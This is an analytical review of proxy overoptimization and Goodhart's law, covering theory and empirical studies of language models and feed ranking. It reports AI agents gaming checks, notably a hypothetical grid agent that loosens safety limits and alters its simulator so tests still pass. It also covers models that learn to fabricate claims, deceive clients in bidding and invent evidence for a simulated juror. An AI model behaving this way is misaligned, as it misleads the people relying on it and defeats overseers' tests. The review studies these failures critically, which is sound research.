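One of the paper's examples shows that when error depends on quality, making a proxy more accurate for some answers can make selection worse. True quality is again standard normal. Answers within one standard deviation of the average have normal errors with mean 0 and variance 4, while the proxy scores all other answers exactly. Only mediocre answers can therefore score far above their quality. As the threshold rises, they make up nearly all of the selected answers, and average true quality approaches 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but selection still favors the top of the mediocre range.) If every answer had the same kind of error, average quality would grow without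 limit.

### Unusual states

In the extremal variant, the size of the error depends on how far optimization has gone. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two forms. In one, people fit too simple a model to ordinary cases, and the terms they left out become important in extreme ones. Suppose the true value of a feature is x − 0.1x², but all the training examples have small x, so the fitted proxy is just x. The marginal shortfall then rises steadily, as in the earlier best-of-n example, and true value peaks at x = 5. In the other, the relationship changes at some boundary. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds its design limit, so a rule linking its readings to storm damage fails for the worst storms.

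Language models can produce an unusual answer simply by sampling often enough. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible answers to one prompt. Two are common, with a probability of 49% each and true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 2% and an acceptability of only 0.4, but it has a superficial feature that the proxy rewards. The proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the proxy ranks the two common answers correctly and makes its mistake on the rare one. Applying best-of-n to these figures gives a complete overoptimization curve:

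| Best of n | Average proxy score | Average true acceptability | Change in acceptability per unit of proxy gain since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 | |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 | +1.6 |
| 16 | 0.626 | 0.762 | −6.8 |
| 64 | 0.635 | 0.537 | −25 |

The early gains come from replacing the second-best answer with the best one. After that, the only way to raise the proxy is to replace the best answer with the rare one, which adds 0.02 to the proxy and subtracts 0.5 from acceptability. The loss per unit of proxy gain is large because the gain is so small. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same failure in trained reward models, whose scores depend mainly on superficial signs of quality once answers no longer resemble the training data.

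### Interventions and manipulation

Selection chooses among existing possibilities, but an intervention can change the relationship between proxy and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest case of the causal variant is a teacher who alters test scores. The scores rise but nobody learns more, so the whole gain is shortfall. In a subtler case, someone uses an accurate model of wind speed to decide where to build windmills, then builds so many in one place that they slow the wind and the model no longer holds. If genuine improvements get harder to find while raising the metric directly stays easy, an optimizer will shift toward raising it directly, and the marginal shortfall will rise toward one unit per unit of gain. Manipulating the metric leaves the true objective level unless it uses up something of value.

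The adversarial variant needs a second party. According to a story that Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly legendary, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward. There were more cobras afterward than before. People need time to notice a reward and find a way to exploit it, so a harm-per-gain ratio measured soon after a metric becomes a target may be too low.

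### Neglected goods

Even when a proxy perfectly measures everything it covers, each further gain can do more harm, because optimizing the proxy takes resources from whatever it omits. The content feed in the first section gained revenue and engagement quality by sacrificing diversity and well-being. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell generalize this problem to a world with any number of valued attributes, only some of which the proxy counts. Increasing any attribute raises true utility, but it also raises a cost function that limits which combinations are possible. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

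Their first theorem is that if optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. Otherwise, the optimizer could slightly reduce a neglected attribute and use the freed resources to raise a counted one, so the state would not be final. According to *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), Wang and Huang have proved the related result that an agent optimizing a finite set of evaluation measures must under-invest in the dimensions of quality those measures leave out.

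The model also explains why the marginal rate rises. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained by spending one more unit of resources on it. Once resources are fully used, the utility lost per unit of utility gained is the neglected attribute's sensitivity divided by the counted attribute's sensitivity. If returns diminish or each further unit of an attribute takes more resources, the counted attribute's sensitivity falls as it grows and the neglected attribute's sensitivity rises as it shrinks, so the ratio increases. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that efficiently optimizing a proxy that counts the most sensitive attributes raises true utility at first, for at least a short distance.

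By their second theorem, optimization eventually brings true utility below any chosen level if a neglected attribute's minimum is low enough and a compactness condition holds. Compactness here means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than any chosen level of utility.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical critique of the model, Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong a condition. His example has two goods, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, and the proxy is x alone. Neither good can fall below zero, and limited resources keep 2ˣ + 2ʸ at or below 20. Maximizing x yields about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. If both goods start at 3 units, utility falls from 6 to 4.25, but if both start at 2, it rises from 4 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether the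 proxy is harmful or helpful. The theorem's guarantee applies only if beauty could fall much further than it can here.

The example also shows the marginal rate rising. Starting from 3 units each of happiness and beauty, spare resources allow happiness to grow to about 3.58 without reducing beauty. After that, each small gain in happiness reduces beauty by 1.5 times the gain at first, and by 19 times the gain at the end. Over this range, happiness grows by only 0.66 units while all 3 units of beauty are lost.

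Compactness is too strong because it fails whenever utility has a lower limit, even though a proxy can still lead to the worst possible outcome in such cases. Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* holds if every best possible state has some neglected feature above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then misses the best state, though it may still improve on the present. *Actual Balance* is stronger. It requires that some neglected feature is above its minimum today, and that reducing it to the minimum would leave the world worse than it is now, whatever else improved. Fully optimizing the proxy then leaves the world worse than it was at the start. In the example, Actual Balance holds when starting at 3 units each but not at 2.

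Neth's conditions capture proxy failure better because they distinguish falling short of the best outcome from doing worse than the baseline. Actual Balance also gives developers a question they can try to answer, which is whether the metric omits anything whose complete loss no improvement in the metric could offset. However, it comes close to assuming its conclusion and, like the original theorems, describes only the long run. Neth acknowledges that predicting how soon the losses begin would require further assumptions about the path optimization takes.

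### Turning at a boundary

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) describes a path that optimization can take. Its agents choose among a finite set of actions in a finite set of states. Each policy can be described by a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Each list is a point in a space of many dimensions, and the points for all possible policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Any reward function increases fastest in one direction in this space. The angle between the proxy's direction and the true objective's direction measures how far the two disagree.

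If the angle is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward. Eventually the path hits a face of the polytope and has to follow that face in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. That direction may lower the true reward.

A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows the turn. The starting policy is at (0, 0), and neither coordinate can exceed 1. The proxy is x + 0.2y and the true objective is x − 0.5y, so their directions are about 38 degrees apart. The path of steepest proxy increase first runs to (1, 0.2), where the proxy has gained 1.04 and the true objective 0.9. It then turns and follows the edge to (1, 1), adding 0.16 to the proxy and subtracting 0.4 from the true objective. Per unit of proxy gain, the true objective rises by about 0.87 before the turn and falls by 2.5 after it.

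On this account, the marginal harm per unit of metric gain is constant between turns and jumps at each one, so a smooth curve fitted to the early part of a run would not predict the jumps. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy's gain per unit of distance decreases along the path, so later stretches are closer to perpendicular to the proxy's direction. This makes a reversal more likely but not inevitable.

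Experiments tested this in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated worlds, with proxies at various angles to the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments, and did so less often when the angle was small. The percentage depends on the mix of environments and proxies, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens in language models.

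The geometry also provides a stopping rule. A developer who knows that the angle between proxy and true reward is at most θ can stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops to sin θ times its maximum possible value, because below that point some true reward within that angle could start to fall. For θ = 30 degrees, the threshold is half the maximum. The rule prevented a drop in every experiment, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It stops as soon as any possible true reward might fall, when most would still be rising. It also fails if the developer underestimates θ.

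### Limited preference data

None of these accounts specifies how much data a proxy needs. Aouad and colleagues derive a limit from the number of preference comparisons used to train it. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K nats from the starting policy, the true gain cannot exceed

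σ √(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

One term in the minimum comes from divergence, since a policy that moves K nats can gain at most σ√(2K). Doubling the gain therefore requires four times the divergence. The other term comes from the comparisons. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the developer knows nothing about the rest. Even a developer with perfect knowledge of those 2pM answers could only choose the best of them, which for normal draws is roughly σ√(2 log(2pM)) above average. Once K exceeds log(2pM), more divergence cannot raise the limit, so the divergence budget should grow only like log M.

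The attainable gain therefore grows very slowly with more data. If p is one half, 1 + 2pM is about M. A thousand comparisons then allow a gain of up to 3.7σ and justify a budget of about 6.9 nats, while a million allow 5.3σ and justify 13.8 nats. This thousandfold increase in data raises the attainable gain by a factor of about 1.4. The factor is larger when fewer answers are relevant. For p = 0.01 it is about 1.8, because a thousand comparisons then cover only about 20 relevant answers.

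To test the predicted growth, Aouad and colleagues trained the earlier proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from their 70-billion-parameter gold model and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with each. They repeated the test with a method that makes high-scoring answers exponentially more likely, and with noisy labels, about a third of them reversed. A straight line in √(log M) fit the peak scores with an R² of about 0.95 to 0.99. For the smallest proxy with clean labels and best-of-n, R² was 0.992 for √(log M), compared with 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M.

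The data clearly support very slow growth, but they don't distinguish well between log M and its square root. With the smallest proxy and noisy labels, log M fitted the best-of-n results very slightly better, at 0.954 against 0.951. The two are hard to tell apart because log M only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and over so short a range its square root is nearly a straight-line function of it.

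The formula gives an upper limit but does not predict a decline. If the proxy were the best possible estimate of each answer's reward given the comparisons, its expected score would equal the expected true reward, and both would level off together. Actual reward models are imperfect estimators, so their scores can keep rising after the true reward has stopped rising.

### Catastrophic outcomes

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, use a similar model and reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They study consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes regardless of the actions that produced them. With such an objective, a designer who doesn't know how to cure a disease can still reward an agent for curing it, but the agent is also free to choose extreme methods.

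A robot with random, untrained controls will fall over and do little harm. A supremely capable robot pursuing a random goal would rearrange the world to suit that goal, and almost any such arrangement would be terrible for people. Marklund and colleagues call an average result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the results of these two robots. In their example, a coding agent manages an electricity grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Both measures improve while the risk of a massive blackout grows.

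Their main theorem gives the least information about human preferences that a proxy must contain for a fully capable optimizer to stay above the threshold:

bits ≥ D(V†, v) / p_max

Here V† is the safety threshold, and v is slightly above the average value of optimizing a random goal. D is the KL divergence, in bits, between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities V† and v. The denominator p_max is the largest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. A small p_max raises the requirement because the designer cannot know which outcomes will be achievable and must identify safe ones for a vast number of contingencies. With made-up values of 0.5 for V†, 0.001 for v and one in a billion for p_max, the proxy needs about four billion bits, while a preference comparison supplies at most one bit.

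The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about similar ones. Marklund and colleagues also consider a case where knowledge carries over perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups, and argue that the requirement could still be enormous. Human preferences probably generalize better than that. Text written by people also contains information about what they want, so a model trained on it does not have to learn everything from comparisons. The theorem is therefore strong evidence that failure is possible under full optimization, but weaker evidence that any particular system is likely to fail.

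Marklund and colleagues also prove that, however little information is available, an agent that optimizes some proxy mildly enough does better than one that knows nothing. They call this Goldilocks' Law. True value therefore rises before it collapses, though the theorem doesn't show where it peaks.

Marklund and colleagues' result differs from Aouad and colleagues' because the two models assume different baselines. In Aouad and colleagues' model, the starting policy already picks answers without knowing their rewards, so an optimizer that runs out of information does no worse than an average answer. In Marklund and colleagues' model, the starting point is a functioning world, which is far better than an outcome chosen at random. The first assumption suits a chatbot selecting among its ordinary answers, while the second better suits an agent that can bring about situations nobody has seen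 before.

### Plateau or reversal

The mechanisms differ most in where the true objective ends up as optimization becomes very strong.

| Mechanism | Path of the true objective |
|---|---|
| Independent normal noise | Keeps rising, by a constant share of the proxy gain |
| Limited data, used as well as possible | Rises, then levels off above the baseline |
| Changing the metric without affecting the goal | Stays level |
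| Independent heavy-tailed error | Rises, then falls back to the baseline |
| Unusual states, or manipulation by other agents | Can fall below the baseline |
| Turning at a boundary | May keep rising or may fall, depending on the angle |
| Neglected goods, under Actual Balance | Ends below the baseline |
| Full optimization of outcomes with too little information | Ends far below the baseline |

When the true score plateaus, further optimization wastes effort but does little harm, whereas in a reversal it undoes earlier gains. If the true score falls below the baseline under a method that favors answers with high proxy scores, independent error cannot fully explain the drop. The developer should then look for something the proxy omits or for unusual answers that it scores too highly.

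## Side effects of training language models to win sales, votes and engagement

A language model trained to win customers may start making false claims. A sale raises the proxy metric whether or not the pitch was true, so researchers have to count false pitches as well as sales.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) measured both harm and metric gain in three simulated markets. In each market, a model was told to write a short message that stayed faithful to a real source text: a sales pitch from an Amazon product description, a campaign speech from a candidate's biography, or a social media post from a news article. Twenty simulated people then each compared two messages about the same product, candidate or event and chose one. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played all 20 people, based on short biographies such as one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

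El and Zou trained two open models of about 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 1,024 source texts per market. In *rejection fine-tuning*, the model writes two messages, the audience votes, and training makes the model more likely to produce the winning message and the reasoning behind it. *Text feedback* also trains the model to predict what each of the 20 audience members thought of the two messages.

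The proxy objective is the audience's choice. The gain is the trained model's share of choices in contests against the untrained model, minus the 50% expected if the two were equal. The harm is the increase, from the untrained model to the trained one, in the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged. GPT-4o classified each message by a yes-or-no criterion, such as whether it contained a number absent from the source text. The messages covered a fresh set of 1,024 source texts per market. Both gain and harm are in percentage points.

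### Harm per point of win rate

Each cell below divides the added harm by the gain.

| Market and harm | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.52 / 0.08 = 6.5 | 0.36 / 0.52 = 0.69 | 0.13 / 6.26 = 0.02 | 0.32 / 5.93 = 0.05 |
| Elections: populism | 3.32 / 2.41 = 1.38 | 3.18 / 3.04 = 1.05 | 1.43 / 4.16 = 0.34 | 1.95 / 4.87 = 0.40 |
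| Elections: disinformation | 1.27 / 2.41 = 0.53 | 1.53 / 3.04 = 0.50 | 1.33 / 4.16 = 0.32 | 1.33 / 4.87 = 0.27 |
| Social media: disinformation | 2.31 / 5.44 = 0.42 | 3.13 / 7.51 = 0.42 | −1.14 / 2.82 = −0.40 | −2.25 / 2.43 = −0.93 |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 0.09 / 5.44 = 0.02 | 0.26 / 7.51 = 0.03 | 0.26 / 2.82 = 0.09 | 0.39 / 2.43 = 0.16 |

Eighteen of the 20 ratios are positive. The highest, 6.5, is for Qwen on sales, where it gained only 0.08 points while flagged pitches rose by about five in 1,024. The ratio is large because the gain was so small. The two negative ratios are for Llama on social media, where its posts won more often after training and contained fewer invented numbers.

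Qwen trained with text feedback on social media looks most like a tradeoff between win rate and harm. Its win rate rose by 7.51 points and disinformation rose by 3.13 points, or 0.42 points per point of win rate. In the same run, unsafe encouragement rose by only 0.03 points per point of win rate. The ratio of harm to gain from training on engagement therefore depends on the type of harm measured, even within one market.

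These ratios are averages over a whole training run, not marginal rates. Each run has only two data points, the untrained model and the finished one, so disinformation might have risen steadily or only after the win rate had stopped improving. El and Zou report a strong positive correlation between gain and harm in eight of ten combinations of model and harm, but each correlation is calculated from only three points, the untrained model and the finished models from two runs that used different methods.

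### The headline percentages

In their abstract, El and Zou write that a 7.5% engagement boost came with 188.6% more disinformation. The 7.5% is in percentage points of win rate, while the 188.6% is a relative increase from a base of 1.66%, or from about 17 to about 49 flagged posts in 1,024. When both are expressed as relative increases, Qwen won 15% more choices than in an even match and produced 189% more flagged posts, a relative rate of about 12.6. The rate is this high mainly because Qwen's posts contained few invented numbers to begin with.

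Training with text feedback reduced the share of Llama's posts containing disinformation from 7.78% to 5.53%, a drop of 28.9%. Qwen's share nearly tripled, to 4.79%, but was still lower than Llama's. Under a limit of 5% of posts, Qwen would have passed and Llama would have failed.

The abstract also has a flaw: two of its three pairs of figures combine different runs. For sales, it sets a 6.3% gain beside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning and the harm from Llama with text feedback. For elections, it sets a 4.9% gain beside 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populism. That gain is Llama's with text feedback, while both harms are Qwen's with rejection fine-tuning. The social media figures do come from a single run. The matched pairs are:

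| Run | Gain in win rate (points) | Relative rise in harm |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 6.26 | Misrepresentation 5.7% |
| Sales, Llama, text feedback | 5.93 | Misrepresentation 14.0% |
| Elections, Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 2.41 | Disinformation 22.3%, populism 12.5% |
| Elections, Llama, text feedback | 4.87 | Disinformation 26.2%, populism 8.5% |

Dividing one run's added harm by another run's gain is a minor mistake in sales, because the text-feedback run has nearly the same gain. The mistake matters more in elections. Dividing Qwen's added populism by Llama's gain gives 0.68 points of populism per point of gain, but the actual rates were 1.38 for Qwen and 0.40 for Llama.

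A higher win rate did not raise total sales, although the abstract calls it an "increase in sales". Every simulated shopper had to buy one of two products, so one seller's gain was the other's loss. If both sellers train the same model in the same way, each wins about 50% of sales again, but the extra misleading pitches remain. The ratios therefore describe the trade-off for the first seller to adopt the method, not for the simulated market as a whole.

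### How much of the gain depends on falsehood

El and Zou describe harm as the cost of competitive success, but the share of messages flagged as harmful limits how much of that success harm can explain. A message that wins every choice is 50 points above an even match. After text feedback, GPT-4o flagged 2.60% of Llama's pitches, so those pitches can have contributed at most 1.3 of the 5.93 points gained in sales. Similarly, posts with invented numbers explain at most 2.4 of Qwen's 7.51 points on social media. Most of the gain in these two runs therefore seems to have been available without the measured harm, though GPT-4o may have missed some misleading messages. The same calculation is inconclusive for populism, because about 30% of Qwen's speeches contained populist language, enough to account for the whole gain.

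A study with human participants supports the sales gain. El and Zou showed 38 people pairs of pitches for 49 products, one from the untrained Llama and one from Llama after text feedback. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in simulation. The reported p-value of 0.00016 is only valid if all 925 choices are independent, but there were about 19 choices per product and 24 per person, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-value implies. The study also can't show how people react to false pitches, since only about one of the 49 would be misleading at the rate GPT-4o found.

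The harm counts are less reliable than the gains. For disinformation, GPT-4o checked only for numbers that were missing from the source. It would flag a post that gave 80 deaths where the article said "at least 78", but would pass one that invented a motive. El and Zou checked 20 examples of each harm by hand. GPT-4o mostly agreed with the human labels, though it missed four of the ten messages that people had labeled as unsafe encouragement. Only ten of the examples for each harm were clean, which is too few to rule out a false-positive rate of a few percent, and many of the measured harm rates are no larger than that.

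El and Zou also repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and urban or rural residence, and the gains held up. Qwen with text feedback again added disinformation on social media at a similar rate, 0.37 points per point of engagement gained, and Llama's rate for sales with text feedback rose from 0.05 to 0.16. But on average, election disinformation did not change, compared with a 25.4% increase in the first experiment, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

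Comparing the untrained models across the two experiments gives a rough check on noise. Their instructions do not mention the audience, so their flag rates should be about the same in both. But GPT-4o flagged 7.78% of the untrained Llama's social media posts in the first experiment and 5.86% in the second. Training cannot have caused this 1.9-point difference, which is nearly as large as the 2.25-point fall used to calculate the ratio of −0.93.

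### Safety and helpfulness in agents

When a model acts through software tools, the harm can be an action instead of a statement. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, used a benchmark called ToolEmu. One language model simulates the tools, and another gives the agent separate scores from 0 to 3 for helpfulness and safety. One of the 144 tasks is to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug, but the instructions don't give the new dose. A Qwen model guessed 1,500 mg twice a day and scored 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. After safety training, it asked for the dose, and its safety score rose by two points to 3 while its helpfulness score fell by one point to 2.

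Plaut used direct preference optimization to train four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters for safety alone, helpfulness alone, one after the other in either order, or both at once. The training used two strengths of constraint. For each resulting model, Plaut plotted the change in safety against the change in helpfulness relative to the original model. The points fell near a downward-sloping line with an R-squared of 0.77.

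R-squared is the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line fit on the other accounts for. It measures how closely the points follow the line. The exchange rate is the line's slope, the average safety lost per point of helpfulness gained between training recipes. A steep line and a shallow one can both have an R-squared of 0.77. The slope also depends on which score the line predicts. At this R-squared, fitting the line to predict helpfulness from safety gives an exchange rate 30% larger than fitting it to predict safety from helpfulness. The safety scores rank kinds of risk, so a drop from "certain no risk" to a possible mild risk counts the same as a drop from a likely mild risk to a likely severe one.

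Each data point is a finished model, so the slope does not show how the trade-off changes during a single training run or how far a given kind of training moves a model along the line. When helpfulness training followed safety training, an average of 84% of the safety gain remained, measured against models trained only on helpfulness, but almost none of the helpfulness gain remained when the order was reversed. A developer who starts with a safe model and optimizes helpfulness may therefore lose little safety in total, even if the loss per point of helpfulness gained is high.

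The amount of safety lost per unit of helpfulness gained isn't fixed. With the same evaluator, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 2.60 for helpfulness and 2.51 for safety, while Qwen 2.5 7B scored 2.17 and 1.47 before Plaut's training. Rewarding both qualities together did not bring the smaller models up to GPT-5.1's combination of scores, although this training used far fewer examples. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) improved the trade-off by removing from each safety update the part likely to damage general ability.

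### Bidders that rewrite their own strategy

Optimization can also happen without retraining. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had agents compete for contracts and then rewrite their own instructions. In one of the 50 scenarios, a client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder charges $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs 10 days but charges $6,500, so neither can honestly meet both terms. After each session, the agent reflects on the result and revises its strategy once. GPT-4o plays both the client and an auditor that knows each bidder's real abilities and counts its false claims.

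When the instructions did not mention deception, all six models won more contracts and deceived more after the revision. GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns containing a falsehood rose from 64% to 78%, so harm rose 0.33 points per point of gain. The other models' ratios ranged from 0.40 to 1.25. GPT-5's ratio would fall to 0.10 if harm were measured as the share of sessions with any falsehood, because 94% of its sessions already had one before the revision, which left little room for an increase.

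The gains in these ratios are doubtful, however. The starting win rates match those Ying and colleagues report for bidding with a single proposal each. In that format, the client is instructed to name one of the two bidders as the winner, yet the first and second bidders' average win rates add up to only about 8%, compared with 100% in the multi-turn format. Part of the apparent improvement may come from a difference in format or in how wins were counted.

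The link between lying more and winning more is also weak. When the instructions allowed deception, Qwen's win rate rose from 12% to 56% while its false claims per session fell slightly, from 3.88 to 3.82. In a smaller test with ten scenarios, Gemini won every contract with instructions to compete honestly. But falsehoods still appeared in about 40% of turns under this guidance, and Gemini and Kimi made more false claims per session than agents with no guidance. Deceptive strategies did transfer better to new scenarios. Qwen's won all of them, compared with 67% for its honesty-guided strategy. This is better evidence that deception generalizes than that each extra win requires more deception.

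### Persuading a simulated juror

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, by Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), came closer to measuring a curve, because it tracked harm at several points during each training run. They trained Qwen models of 4 and 8 billion parameters to act as prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The prosecutor has a fixed list of evidence and three rounds to persuade a simulated juror. The reward is the rise in the juror's stated probability of guilt, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Another model checks the prosecutor's claims against the list to find invented ones.

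With a skeptical juror who started at 10%, 100 training steps increased the average shift in belief from 49 to 86 percentage points for the smaller model and from 37 to 86 for the larger. Invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six, or roughly 0.14 extra claims per added point of belief for the smaller model and 0.10 for the larger. By the end, nearly every game contained false information, so only the count of claims could measure any further harm. A juror who starts at 10% can move by at most 90 points, so if invented claims keep increasing near that limit, the number of extra claims per added point will rise steeply.

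An analysis of 8,800 transcripts suggests why fabrication spread. After adjusting for the case and the prompt, Wei and colleagues found that misrepresentation, coercive language and false information were among the strategies most strongly associated with belief in guilt. Logical argument was also associated with it. The reward did not depend on which of these strategies the model used. When they added a penalty for misleading and coercive strategies, use of those strategies fell by more than half, while persuasion still improved by about a quarter. The amount of harm per unit of persuasion gained therefore depends on the reward as well as the task.

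Fabrication was probably unusually effective because the simulated juror was told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was always true. The same model also judged the transcripts. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of those judgments in a sample of 30 games, but the sample included only untrained models and models trained with the penalty, not the models that fabricated most.

El and Zou's audience and Ying and colleagues' client could not independently check claims either. Real customers can read reviews, return products and stop trusting a seller. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalize fabrication, which would make it less useful for winning. The harm-to-gain ratios from these simulations are more relevant to markets where buyers cannot check what they are told.

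Harm does not always rise this much. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reported a deception rate of 21% at baseline and 23–25% after training on business-directed examples. Fifty steps of reinforcement learning produced no statistically clear change. Wei and colleagues trained for twice as many steps, which may explain part of the difference.

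### Engagement with real users

Meta has tested engagement-optimized chat models on people instead of simulated audiences. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven of the eight versions deployed after the public launch increased engagement in week-long randomized tests.

The exception, version 12, was a case of overoptimization with real users. On user conversations, the reward model preferred its replies 70.7% of the time over those of the previous version, compared with 50–65% for successful versions, but engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Meta then aimed to keep this preference rate below 65%.

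Across the project, the share of replies that violated a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8% while engagement grew. Meta was training the models to follow instructions as well as to engage users, so the result reflects the combined training and not engagement optimization alone. Each live test lasted seven days, too short to detect harms that build up over months of use, such as emotional dependence on a character.

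## Audits that compare engagement-ranked feeds with a baseline feed

Meta could see how each new chat model changed engagement because it runs the apps. Researchers who audit a social media feed from outside usually lack that data, because the company keeps its records of time spent, return visits and revenue private. They can use a browser extension, or a data connection supplied by the platform, to record which posts the feed showed people, and they can survey those people about their reactions. Outside audits therefore tend to measure harm much better than gain.

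An audit also needs a counterfactual, which is what people would have seen without the ranking. Some researchers collect a user's ranked feed and the same user's chronological feed at the same moment. Differences between people then cancel out, but the comparison can't show how either feed changes behavior over time. To measure that, researchers have to assign users to different feeds at random and wait several weeks. If a platform permits custom feeds, they can also write the ranking algorithm themselves, so they know exactly what it does, though it may differ from any algorithm a company uses.

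### Amplification and the missing gain

*Amplification* is exposure to a type of content under the ranking, relative to exposure under the baseline. If hostile posts make up 8% of a ranked feed and 5% of a chronological one, the ranking amplifies them by 60%. Auditors often compare shares like these because they record the same number of posts from each feed. But an engaging feed also keeps people reading for longer, which exposes them to more posts of every kind, and shares don't measure that increase.

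Write s₁ for the harmful share of the ranked feed, s₀ for the harmful share of the baseline feed, and g for the proportional increase in posts viewed. The number of extra harmful posts per extra post viewed is then

s₁ + (s₁ − s₀) / g

The first term covers the extra posts, of which a share s₁ is harmful. The second covers the posts people would have viewed anyway, which now include more harmful ones. In the example, if the ranking raises viewing by 20%, every hundred extra posts come with 23 extra hostile posts. If it raises viewing by only 2%, they come with 158. Amplification is 60% in both cases, so auditors can't distinguish them without knowing g.

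The value of s₀ depends on the choice of baseline. A chronological feed is convenient because several platforms offer one, its rule is easy to state, and it makes no predictions about engagement. It isn't neutral, though. It favors people who post constantly, and its content depends on the inventory, the set of posts eligible to appear. Iyer and Schroeder (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the First Studies*, recall a bug that filled Facebook feeds with every post made to any page a user followed. They expect that a chronological feed of friends' original posts would perform very differently from one that also included posts from every group and comments by every friend. An amplification figure therefore means little unless the audit specifies the inventory. (Iyer previously worked at Meta, on improving Facebook's effects on society.)

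### Two feeds from the same Twitter users

Milli and colleagues preregistered their Twitter audit, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. Between 11 and 27 February 2023, their 806 participants installed a Chrome extension that copied the top of their ranked timeline while an overlay hid it. At the same time, the researchers requested each person's chronological timeline through Twitter's API. Participants then rated the tweets from both timelines, shuffled together.

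The tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more anxiety (0.23) and sadness (0.22). For political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Readers also felt angrier after reading the algorithm's political tweets, by 0.37, and worse about the opposing side, by 0.17. The audit tested 26 outcomes, enough for one or two to look significant by chance, but every significant result remained significant after a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 1%. Readers may misjudge an author's emotions, so the researchers also had GPT-4 label the tweets, and its labels differed between the feeds in the same direction.

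They then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 collected tweets by whether that person wanted to see more like them, and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's. However, the drop in partisanship and hostility came almost entirely from removing tweets that leaned toward the opposing side or attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the opposing side remained about as common. Ranking by stated preferences may therefore reduce average hostility by showing people more of what they already agree with.

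The researchers seemed to avoid this side effect by breaking ties according to whether a tweet was hostile, instead of at random. Hostile content fell sharply, and exposure to the reader's own side did not increase. Both versions drew on only about 20 tweets, half of them selected by the engagement algorithm, so civil tweets from the opposing side may have been scarce. A platform would have far more tweets to choose from.

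This audit measured harm but not the gain in engagement. Nobody used the re-ranked feeds, so their effect on engagement is unknown. For Twitter's own algorithm, Milli and colleagues cite the company's internal tests, in which it kept people on the platform longer than a chronological feed did. Dividing the 0.24 standard deviations of added hostility in political tweets by that gain would combine results from different users at different times. The audit's participants were also unusually young, as 53% were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33% of Twitter users in a 2020 national survey.

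### Feeds built for Bluesky

Brady and colleagues built the feeds for their Bluesky experiment themselves, so they didn't depend on a company's algorithm. Kellogg Insight identifies the paper as *Redesigning Algorithms to Intervene on Social Norm Misperceptions During a National Election*, published in Nature in 2026. The experiment had an engagement-based feed, a redesigned feed, and a chronological feed, which serves as the baseline for amplification. The researchers surveyed all three groups weekly.

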